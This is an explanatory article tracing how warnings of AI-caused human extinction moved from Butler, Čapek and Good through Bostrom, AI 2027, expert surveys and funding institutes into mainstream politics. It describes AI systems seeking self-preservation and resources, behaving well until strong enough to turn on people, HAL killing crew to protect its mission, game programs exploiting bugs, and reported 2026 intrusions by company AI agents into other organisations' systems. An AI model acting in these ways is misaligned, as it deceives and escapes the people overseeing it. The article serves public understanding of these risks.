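# How warnings of human extinction from AI moved from science fiction into mainstream politics

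## What the claim is, who carried it, and what counts as mainstream

The claim is that people may build artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than themselves, lose control of it, and then die out or permanently lose the power to decide their own future. Researchers call this an existential risk, meaning one that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future prospects. For most of a century the idea appeared mainly in novels and films. By 2026 legislators were writing bills about it and the heads of AI companies were repeating it. How the claim spread is a separate question from whether it is true, though people who argue about one often end up arguing about the other.

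The usual argument starts with AI companies' efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as a person across most mental tasks. An AGI could do AI research, so it could help design a better successor, which could do the same in turn. This loop is known as recursive self-improvement, the term Fortune (2026) used when reporting on worried staff inside the companies. The loop might end in superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms humans at almost every mental task. Getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend is called alignment, and nobody has a method that would reliably achieve it for a superintelligence. A misaligned system could be dangerous without hating anyone, because staying switched on and controlling more resources would help it reach almost any goal, and humans could threaten both. AI safety researchers call this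 last step instrumental convergence.

The loss of control could be gradual. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper summarised in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), describes a scenario in which several systems of society each drift away from human influence.

The claim that AI could escape human control and cause extinction is often reported alongside other dangers from AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) considers four possible causes of an AI catastrophe: AI that escapes control, malicious use by people, a competitive race that pushes companies and armies into recklessness, and accidents inside careless organisations. Malicious use could also kill enormous numbers of people, for instance if terrorists used AI to design a pathogen, but there a human being chooses the harm, whereas AI could escape control without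 anyone intending harm. Races and accidents are more closely related to the claim about lost control because they are reasons why control might fail. Job loss, biased decisions and surveillance hurt particular people, many of them already, but hardly anyone expects them to end the species. These dangers are less clearly separated in politics. The 2023 statement on "the risk of extinction from AI", for example, named no mechanism, so people with quite different fears could sign it.

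### How experts divide

People in the field wryly use "p(doom)" for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from under 0.01% for the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These figures are hard to compare because people differ in what they mean by "doom" and how much time they allow for it. The same list puts the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* puts it at 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three more estimates from September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said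 about 50%, without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown first.

Surveys are a better guide to expert opinion than the statements of famous people with strong views. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, when, they noted, some people still ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. The best-known later series comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley group focused on existential risk. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to long-run outcomes as bad as human extinction. Three questions directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment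 had median answers of 5% or 10%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Still, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

The answers vary widely around the medians. Kauk re-examined 1,321 replies to one of the direct questions and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2% and the median was 5%, so a minority of very worried respondents pulls the average up.

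Some researchers distrust such surveys. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected to the wording, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the complaint that questions like these push respondents towards the idea of an existential threat. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study that produced lower estimates. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. But that study's question was narrower, because it set a deadline and left out human disempowerment.

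A team at University College London asked researchers a different question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers named existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) came well ahead, and bias (4.5%) and privacy (4.0%) slightly ahead. Karanam takes this as a corrective to the headlines, but it is a weaker one than it looks, because a researcher can think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about misinformation. The two surveys therefore don't contradict each other. Tech Brew (2025) dates the London fieldwork to the summer of 2024 and adds that 54% of the researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks.

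People with similar training disagree a lot about the risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sorted 111 respondents into two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves. The other sees future AI as an agent likely to develop its own drives, such as self-preservation. Members of the tool camp knew less of the safety literature, and 63% of all respondents had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence". Field concludes that clearer explanation would help. That may be right, but worry could just as well lead people to read more of the literature. Only 10% of those who received the survey answered it, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers from a single fellowship programme.

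Opinion also depends on how fast AI is expected to progress. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts judged a deadly AI-related global catastrophe five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. In 2023, 35% of respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues said that slower progress would make them more optimistic. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The surveys' questions differ, so the higher figure at most suggests that support for a slowdown has grown.

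In the main experiment, Kauk put one of the AI Impacts questions to 241 AI language models. Their answers clustered around 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models largely echo what people have written, and warns that their answers may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

### What the academic papers take for granted

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) examines what the predictions are based on. On 27 September 2024, the researchers searched two large scholarly indexes, Scopus and Web of Science, for publications that combine AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They found 233 records and, after removing duplicates and off-topic results, kept 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each one. They wanted to know how the papers define AI, how they handle time and probability,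 and what they say about the money, hardware and institutions that AI development needs.

The reviewers found that the literature rests largely on unexamined assumptions. Many papers treat AI and humans as rivals. A considerable share assume that future machines will have consciousness or autonomy without explaining how either would arise. Probability estimates are common, and the reviewers argue that they make guesses look objective. Almost none of the papers discuss chips, investment, ownership or regulation. One exception is the work of the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and declining research productivity are obstacles to runaway growth in machine intelligence.

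The criticism is useful, though it relies on "many" and "almost no" rather than counts. The two indexes also leave out most of the blog posts, books and institute reports where people have made this argument. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the predicted futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible trajectories, but they have not shown this, because an unexamined assumption can still be correct.

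The review also misses everything after September 2024, when its search ended. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that in 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems. An author writing now can argue from such incidents, which happened after the 81 papers were written.

### Who carried the claim

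Fiction writers first made the idea of human extinction from AI familiar. Institutes then argued that it could happen and began to study it. One of the oldest, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, dates from 2000. Much of the institutes' money has come from donors in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, donors and campaigners who treat catastrophe from advanced AI as a priority.

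Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have also spread the claim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Separately from their employers, 1,171 company staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Journalists, campaigners and politicians took the claim to people who did not read technical papers.

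Some people have held more than one of these roles. Elon Musk has run an AI company, allied himself with President Trump, and advised the Future of Life Institute, which organised one of the 2023 letters. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed warnings and later chaired a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for AI.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) distinguish the people who warn of extinction from two rival camps. Accelerationists, represented in the study by a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, want AI development to go as fast as possible. Critics of present harms, such as the Distributed AI Research Institute, regard bias, surveillance and labour exploitation as the urgent problems. Oldenburg and Papyshev read only one text from each camp, so their scheme is better for sorting positions than for measuring how many people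 hold them. Opponents of the warnings often use "doomers", a mostly hostile label, for people who think catastrophe from AI is likely. Some also suspect regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it should restrain.

### Four tests of being mainstream

Four ideas from the study of media and politics help describe how a claim like this spreads. Agenda-setting is the power of the media or campaigners to decide which issues people think about. Framing is choosing which aspects of an issue to stress, which shapes how readers understand it. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the editor who puts the story on the front page is setting the agenda, and the reporter who chooses between "security lapse" and "first sign of lost control" is framing it. The Overton window is the range of positions a politician can hold at a given time without seeming extreme.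 Campaigners try to move it, sometimes by demanding more than they expect to get. Signatures and endorsements can start an information cascade, in which people copy earlier people's visible choices instead of using their own information, so later signatures add little evidence to the first few.

"Mainstream" is a vague word, but four tests make it more precise. All four measure how far the claim has spread, so a false claim could pass them all.

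1. Regular, serious news coverage. General news organisations have to report the claim as a matter of public concern, and to keep doing so between dramatic events. On 9 September 2026 Axios published an explainer on p(doom), Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. That is serious coverage, but one busy week would not make it regular.
2. Use by heads of government. A president or prime minister has to raise the claim in public or answer it. Endorsing it is the stronger form; having to reject it is the weaker. When Trump turned down calls for a slowdown in September 2026, blaming "negative forces" for bringing the subject up, that was at most the weaker form.
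3. Bills in legislatures. The text has to deal with catastrophe or loss of control, so a bill on deepfakes or chatbots for children doesn't count. Introducing a bill is easy in most legislatures, which makes a vote or a signature much better evidence than a draft.
4. Recognition by the general public. People with no special interest in technology have to know the claim, whether or not they believe it. Polls on the speed of AI are a poor measure here, since someone may want a slowdown for the sake of jobs. A question like the one behind The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) comes closer.

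### Timeline to December 2026

- **1863:** Samuel Butler argues in a New Zealand newspaper that machines are evolving and will one day rule over humans.
- **1921:** Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots wipe out humanity, reaches the stage in Czechoslovakia.
- **1965:** The mathematician I. J. Good describes an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines.
- **March 1993:** Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, presents "The Coming Technological Singularity" at a symposium.
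- **2014:** The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, and Musk calls AI "our biggest existential threat".
- **March and May 2023:** Scientists and company leaders sign two public letters, one asking for a six-month pause and one warning of extinction.
- **September 2023:** Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeats the extinction warning to the European Parliament.
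- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from advanced AI models.
- **July 2026:** Employees of frontier developers publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
- **September 2026:** Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning, and Trump rejects calls for a slowdown.
- **November 2026:** Sandle reports that most researchers in a new survey want frontier AI development to slow or stop.

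## From science fiction to argued warning

Many old stories resemble today's warnings about AI, but resemblance alone doesn't show that the stories influenced the warnings. The evidence is better in a few cases, where a scientist cited a novel, advised a film director or also wrote novels. Those cases connect a newspaper letter of 1863 with a philosopher's bestseller of 2014.

### Butler, Čapek and Turing

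*Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius", appeared in *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. Its author was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who farmed sheep in the colony and had read Darwin. Butler treated machines as a new kind of life that had begun with the lever, the wedge and the screw. He argued that people were building their own successors, and ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed. He reused the idea in "The Book of the Machines", part of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne recounts in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. In the novel, the people of Erewhon have been persuaded by that book and have destroyed almost three centuries' worth of inventions. Some readers thought Butler was mocking Darwin, which he denied.

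People feed, repair and improve Butler's machines because they benefit from doing so, until people can no longer live without the machines. The machines never rebel, which makes the scenario closer to the recent idea of gradual disempowerment than to most robot films.

The robot rebellion comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which also introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial people made in a factory as cheap workers. After one of the factory's scientists makes some of them more human, they come to resent their masters and kill every human except one builder. They want what an oppressed class might want, which fits a play from the years just after the Russian Revolution. The play does not argue that real machines would behave this way.

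In about 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing brought *Erewhon* into an argument about thinking machines, in a talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester. The talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, questioned the common claim that a machine cannot think for you. Near the end, Turing argued that if machines could think, they would soon overtake humans, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control", and cited *Erewhon* for the idea. He did not explain why the machines would want control. The remark was brief and partly meant to tease intellectuals who feared for their jobs.

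### Good's argument, step by step

I. J. Good had been a statistician on Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), turned the passing remark into an argument that people still cite:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
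3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. The better machines could do the same, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Good added that people seldom made this last point outside science fiction, and that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

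The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4. A machine that is better than people at design can improve on what people have built, including itself, so one round of improvement follows fairly easily, but an endless series does not. Suppose the first redesign adds 10% to the machine's original ability, and each later round adds *r* times as much as the round before. The total gain is 10% × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …). If *r* is one half, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never reaches 20%. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. When Good wrote "unquestionably", he assumed that *r* stays high, but nothing in the definition of an ultraintelligent machine guarantees it. Ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which is one of the philosopher David Thorstad's objections.

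An intelligence explosion also has to be fast. Better machines require chips, electricity and experiments as well as clever designs, and if each round of improvement had to wait five years for a new factory, people would have time to react. Defenders can reply that much of the improvement is in software, which needs no new factory. They can also reply that the machine need not be as broadly capable as the one Good described, because one that was superb at AI research and mediocre at everything else could still start the loop.

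Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good*, an entry in a collection of AI predictions, correctly marks the forecast as wrong. The error weakens his record as a forecaster more than his argument, which is about what happens once such a machine exists.

Today's readers may be more surprised by Good's optimism. He opens the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine soon. Step 5 includes docility as a condition but doesn't discuss it further. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good reread that opening in 1998 and suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

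Researchers also influenced science fiction. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on supercomputers for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), according to You On AI Field Guide's *I. J. Good*, and Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name credits a fictional breakthrough in neural networks to "Minsky and Good". It is unclear how much of the film's computer, HAL 9000, came from Good. HAL is a different sort of villain from Čapek's robots. In Clarke's telling, HAL's orders require it to report accurately to the crew but also to hide the mission's purpose from them, and it kills astronauts to protect the mission.

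### From resentment to a badly chosen goal

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already described HAL's kind of failure in general terms. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he warned that if people start a machine they cannot easily interrupt, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. His book *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) illustrates the danger by retelling W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple use a magic paw to wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. The couple suffer because their wish did not fully express what they wanted, not because the paw is malicious.

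Vernor Vinge was both a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction novelist. His 1993 paper "The Coming Technological Singularity", written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, predicted that within thirty years humans would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon after. Vinge quoted Good's argument but objected to its last step, saying that such a machine would not be our tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also said that science fiction writers had felt the problem first, because when they tried to write about the far future, they could not see past the arrival of greater minds. The paper named Good's explosion the singularity and predicted a gloomier outcome than Good had, but it still said little about what goals the machines would have. Its readers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder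 of MIRI.

Bill Joy brought the worry to a much larger public in April 2000 with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired*. Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, so it was hard to dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might copy themselves and spread beyond anyone's control, and he proposed that humanity give up some lines of research. The essay drew on engineering and on novels, including Frank Herbert's *The White Plague*, in which a vengeful biologist releases a disease. Joy's argument was broader and less precise than Good's, and much of it concerned people who misuse a technology. Few people in the industry supported his proposal to give up research.

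Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the missing explanation of why a machine might threaten humanity. The argument rests mainly on two claims. The first, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not be wise or kind. The second, instrumental convergence, is that some things help with almost any goal, including surviving, gaining resources, getting smarter and keeping the goal itself unchanged. Bostrom's best-known example combines the two claims in a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has nothing against people, but they would be in its way as it turned the planet into paperclips and paperclip factories.

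Bostrom also gives a reason why tests might miss the problem. A weak machine with bad goals would do best to behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, a step Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. If this is right, years of good behaviour would be weak evidence of safety. The argument annoys critics because it lets a believer read good behaviour as consistent with danger.

Čapek's robots kill because they have become like us, but it is easy to doubt that a machine would feel pride or resentment. Bostrom's paperclip maker kills without such feelings, and the story requires only a capable system that pursues a goal its makers specified badly. Engineers already knew small examples of that, such as game-playing programs that ran up points by exploiting bugs.

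The newer story also has weaknesses. Bostrom wrote before large language models, and his book often pictures a machine with one fixed goal that follows its instructions absurdly literally. Current systems learn from human writing and are fairly good at guessing what a person meant. Defenders answer that a system can understand what people want without being motivated to do it, and that training can reward the appearance of success. The orthogonality thesis is also only a claim that clever machines with terrible goals are possible, not an estimate of how likely anyone is to build one.

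Bostrom's *Superintelligence* still opens with a fable, in which sparrows decide to raise an owl as a servant and put off the question of how to tame it. Within weeks of publication, Elon Musk recommended the book to his followers and compared AI's dangers with those of nuclear weapons. The book became a bestseller, although it is a dense work of philosophy.

### Easy to picture, easy to dismiss

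Most people have never read Good or Bostrom and get the idea from films. For a 2019 paper, "Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality", the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. For instance, the hope that AI will give its owners power over others goes with the fear that it will rise up against them. These go together because a machine powerful enough to win a war for its owners could also endanger them.

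Films make a campaigner's warning much easier to explain. A listener who has seen *The Terminator* (1984) already knows what it would mean for machines to take over, and needs no definition of instrumental convergence. But the listener also knows that it was a film, so an opponent can answer the film instead of the argument. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His point about timing was reasonable then, but it didn't address the paperclip argument, which involves neither robots nor malice.

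The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* in 2018. The report found that popular English-language stories about AI focus heavily on humanlike robots and on extremes of utopia and catastrophe, and warned that this could draw public debate away from the issues that existing AI raises. Because the report drew on workshops and expert discussion, it is better evidence of what the stories contain than of how they affect people.

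A survey by Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan, published in 2019 as "Scary Robots", asked 1,078 people in Britain about eight common stories of AI's future, four hopeful and four frightening. Only two, AI making life easier and AI extending life, produced more excitement than concern. Asked to explain AI, about a quarter of respondents described robots. This is consistent with films shaping how people picture AI, but it can't show that films made anyone afraid, since people who already dislike machines may remember films about robots better.

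Fiction also remains part of the political vocabulary. In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) used the title of Mary Shelley's 1818 novel to label the US vice president's half-sceptical position on AI.

### Did a film frighten President Biden?

The most famous example of fiction supposedly influencing a government is much weaker than its reputation. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported that day in *Biden signing new AI order*, for the Associated Press, that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with Biden, told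 the reporters that if the president had not been worried about AI beforehand, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about".

Reed took it for granted that Biden was already concerned, but press coverage then gave the film a larger role. Two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the film's AI "helped inspire" the order. The A.V. Club made the stronger claim in its headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible—Dead Reckoning*.

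The rest of the Associated Press report makes that version hard to believe. Biden's science advisers and his Cabinet had each discussed AI at two meetings. In June, a month before the film reached American cinemas, Biden told campaigners in San Francisco to take as long as they needed on the subject. According to Reed, Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of sound. The order's plans for labelling AI-generated content fit those experiences much better than the sunken submarine in the film. The film may have made Biden somewhat more worried, but the only evidence for this is one aide's remark, which sounds like a joke.

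### AI 2027, a story written to persuade

Some people now write fiction about AI specifically to influence readers. The most successful example is *AI 2027*, an online scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting non-profit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the scenario as the promised sequel to "What 2026 Looks Like", which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021.

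The forecaster Eli Lifland, another of the writers, described the team's work in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Lifland wrote most of a first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and the team worked for nine more months. Romeo Dean, working part-time, forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander spent far less time on the project than the others, but he rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. Lifland thinks this contributed greatly to the scenario's success. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also used war games, trend lines and expert comments.

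They chose a story because working out each month in detail forced them to decide what they believed and gave critics something definite to attack. Lifland also says that a scenario feels more "pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and that people read it to the end.

The plot follows Good's argument, adding dates and a rival superpower. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI that can almost fully automate coding by early 2027. China steals the model. The AI speeds up research into its own successors, and within about a year it is a superintelligence. It shows signs of working against its makers, and an employee leaks them to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other the company slows down for a few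 months, switches to a safer design and keeps control. The team tried to write a good ending that depended less on luck, but could not make the international politics believable.

Each specific event makes the whole story less likely to come true, but may also make it more convincing to readers. Lifland acknowledges that for the AI's exact goals, the team picked a possibility they thought had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. They included the second ending partly so that readers would not think them more certain of disaster than they were.

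About a million people visited the site in the first few weeks, and Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later interview with Kokotajlo, put the eventual readership in the millions. Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, excluding "the ultimate Skynet scenario", a reference to the machine enemy in *The Terminator*. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

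Vance's answer divided people who wanted a slowdown. Some took it as proof that the scenario had backfired, because its most powerful reader had come away thinking about a race with China, which is half the plot. Others were pleased that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. In *AI #117*, an issue of his newsletter on AI, Zvi Mowshowitz praised Vance for "actually thinking about it for real". Vance's later statements support the pessimists. Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, reported in September that Vance had told Americans not to be scared and called the AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse".

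In July 2026 the team published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out what they think governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement, check that both are complying, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Lawfare describes the method as "scenario scrutiny", in which the writers work through a policy event by event to find where it would fail. On 30 September Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee.

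### How the forecast is doing

Many people read the title *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the team's most likely year for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought AGI was as likely as not, was 2028. Outside critics then found faults in the model behind the dates, and the team accepted and corrected some of them. Around the beginning of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was about 2030.

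*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, compared the story with events. Progress on the quantities it had predicted was about 65% as fast as in the story. The predicted score on a well-known programming test was 85% by mid-2025, but the best model managed 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted, and this is the quantity that matters most to Good's argument. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, though they published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result.

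The forecast dates then began to move earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could take over a leading company's software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because coding systems had improved faster than the team expected. The large change came on 10 November. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Based on those figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

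Everyone who wrote the update now expects that, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company in 2027 will be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Several simple extrapolations support their forecast, giving dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Still, the biggest single influence on the new forecast was an estimate for one company by one evaluator, METR, which would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The team posted the update quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors. Mowshowitz (2026) gave the many sceptics their own section in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

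So far, the team has been able to check only its predictions about the speed of AI progress. Revenue and test scores don't show whether a superintelligence would turn on people, and the story is more extreme on that question than the team's own views. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone at below 50%, because keeping humans alive would take so few of its resources.

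## The institutes and donors that made it an organised cause

Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* while heading an Oxford research institute funded largely by gifts and grants. That arrangement was typical of the field. Donors paid for institutes, the institutes published papers and gave their staff credentials, and some of those staff moved on to AI companies, think tanks, newsrooms and governments. This process took more than twenty years, and very little money was available for the first ten.

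### Five institutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 20-year-old, founded MIRI, the oldest of the five, in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original aim was to make advanced AI arrive sooner, and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, funded it. Yudkowsky then came to think that advanced AI could threaten humanity, and by 2005 the institute was working on how to control it. The investor Peter Thiel helped fund the institute's conferences from 2006, but in 2011 its offices were still four apartments in downtown Berkeley.

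Yudkowsky had no degree, and few academics read his essays, but Bostrom had academic standing. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute within an Oxford school that the computing author James Martin had endowed. In 2008 he co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press book with a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI, so scholars could now cite an academic source for the argument. Open Philanthropy, a large American donor, later promised the institute up to about £13.4 million over three years.

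Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Bostrom blamed bureaucracy, since the Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later let the remaining contracts lapse. By then many of its people had left. Allan Dafoe, who had started a centre on AI governance there, worked at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung had moved to OpenAI and then to the British government's AI Safety Institute.

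The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge grew out of a taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011, which the philosopher Huw Price shared with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype. Tallinn told Price that in his gloomier moments he thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. They founded the centre in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees, and Tallinn provided early funding. Rees had been president of the Royal Society, which made the centre hard to dismiss as science fiction. The centre also studies pandemics, climate change and other dangers besides AI.

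Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others. The institute aimed to bring working AI researchers into the discussion, and it later became known for its open letters. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave it $10 million. Most of the money went to research teams, many of them at universities, so a computer scientist could now study AI safety on a normal academic grant.

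A much larger gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent Buterin a huge number of their tokens without being asked, and he gave some to the Future of Life Institute. The institute valued the gift at about $665 million in its accounts, though it might have raised less in cash, because selling many such tokens drives their price down. Still, few non-profits in any field have received as much from one person, and the gift left the institute far less dependent on other donors.

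The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco is the youngest of the five. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher known for tests that AI companies use to compare their models, co-founded it in 2022. It offers computing power to safety researchers and runs courses, and in 2023 it organised the one-sentence statement on extinction. Open Philanthropy gave it about $5 million in its first year, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave it $6.5 million shortly before going bankrupt.

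Paul Christiano's career shows how these institutes connected with companies and the state. In 2014, as a graduate student, he co-wrote a paper with MIRI researchers on cooperation between computer programs. He later led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, then founded a research non-profit whose testing team became METR. In 2024 the US government appointed him head of safety at its new AI Safety Institute.

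MIRI has largely given up on the technical research it pioneered. In January 2024 it announced that it had shifted its priorities to policy and public communication, because it no longer expected the research to succeed in time. It now wants an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans.

### Effective altruism and the case for paying

MIRI and Bostrom's institute both existed before effective altruism had a name, but the movement gave the cause most of its later money and many of its recruits. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities that do the most good per dollar. Ord also worked at Bostrom's institute, which shared an office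 with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

A movement that began by comparing malaria charities ended up funding research on superintelligence because it judged grants by expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. If a $10 million grant lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save an expected 8,000 of the eight billion people alive, at $1,250 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that saving a life through its best global health charities costs several thousand dollars, so the AI grant looks better. Longtermists, who hold that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in today's decisions, would also count all the people who might live later, which raises the grant's expected value further.

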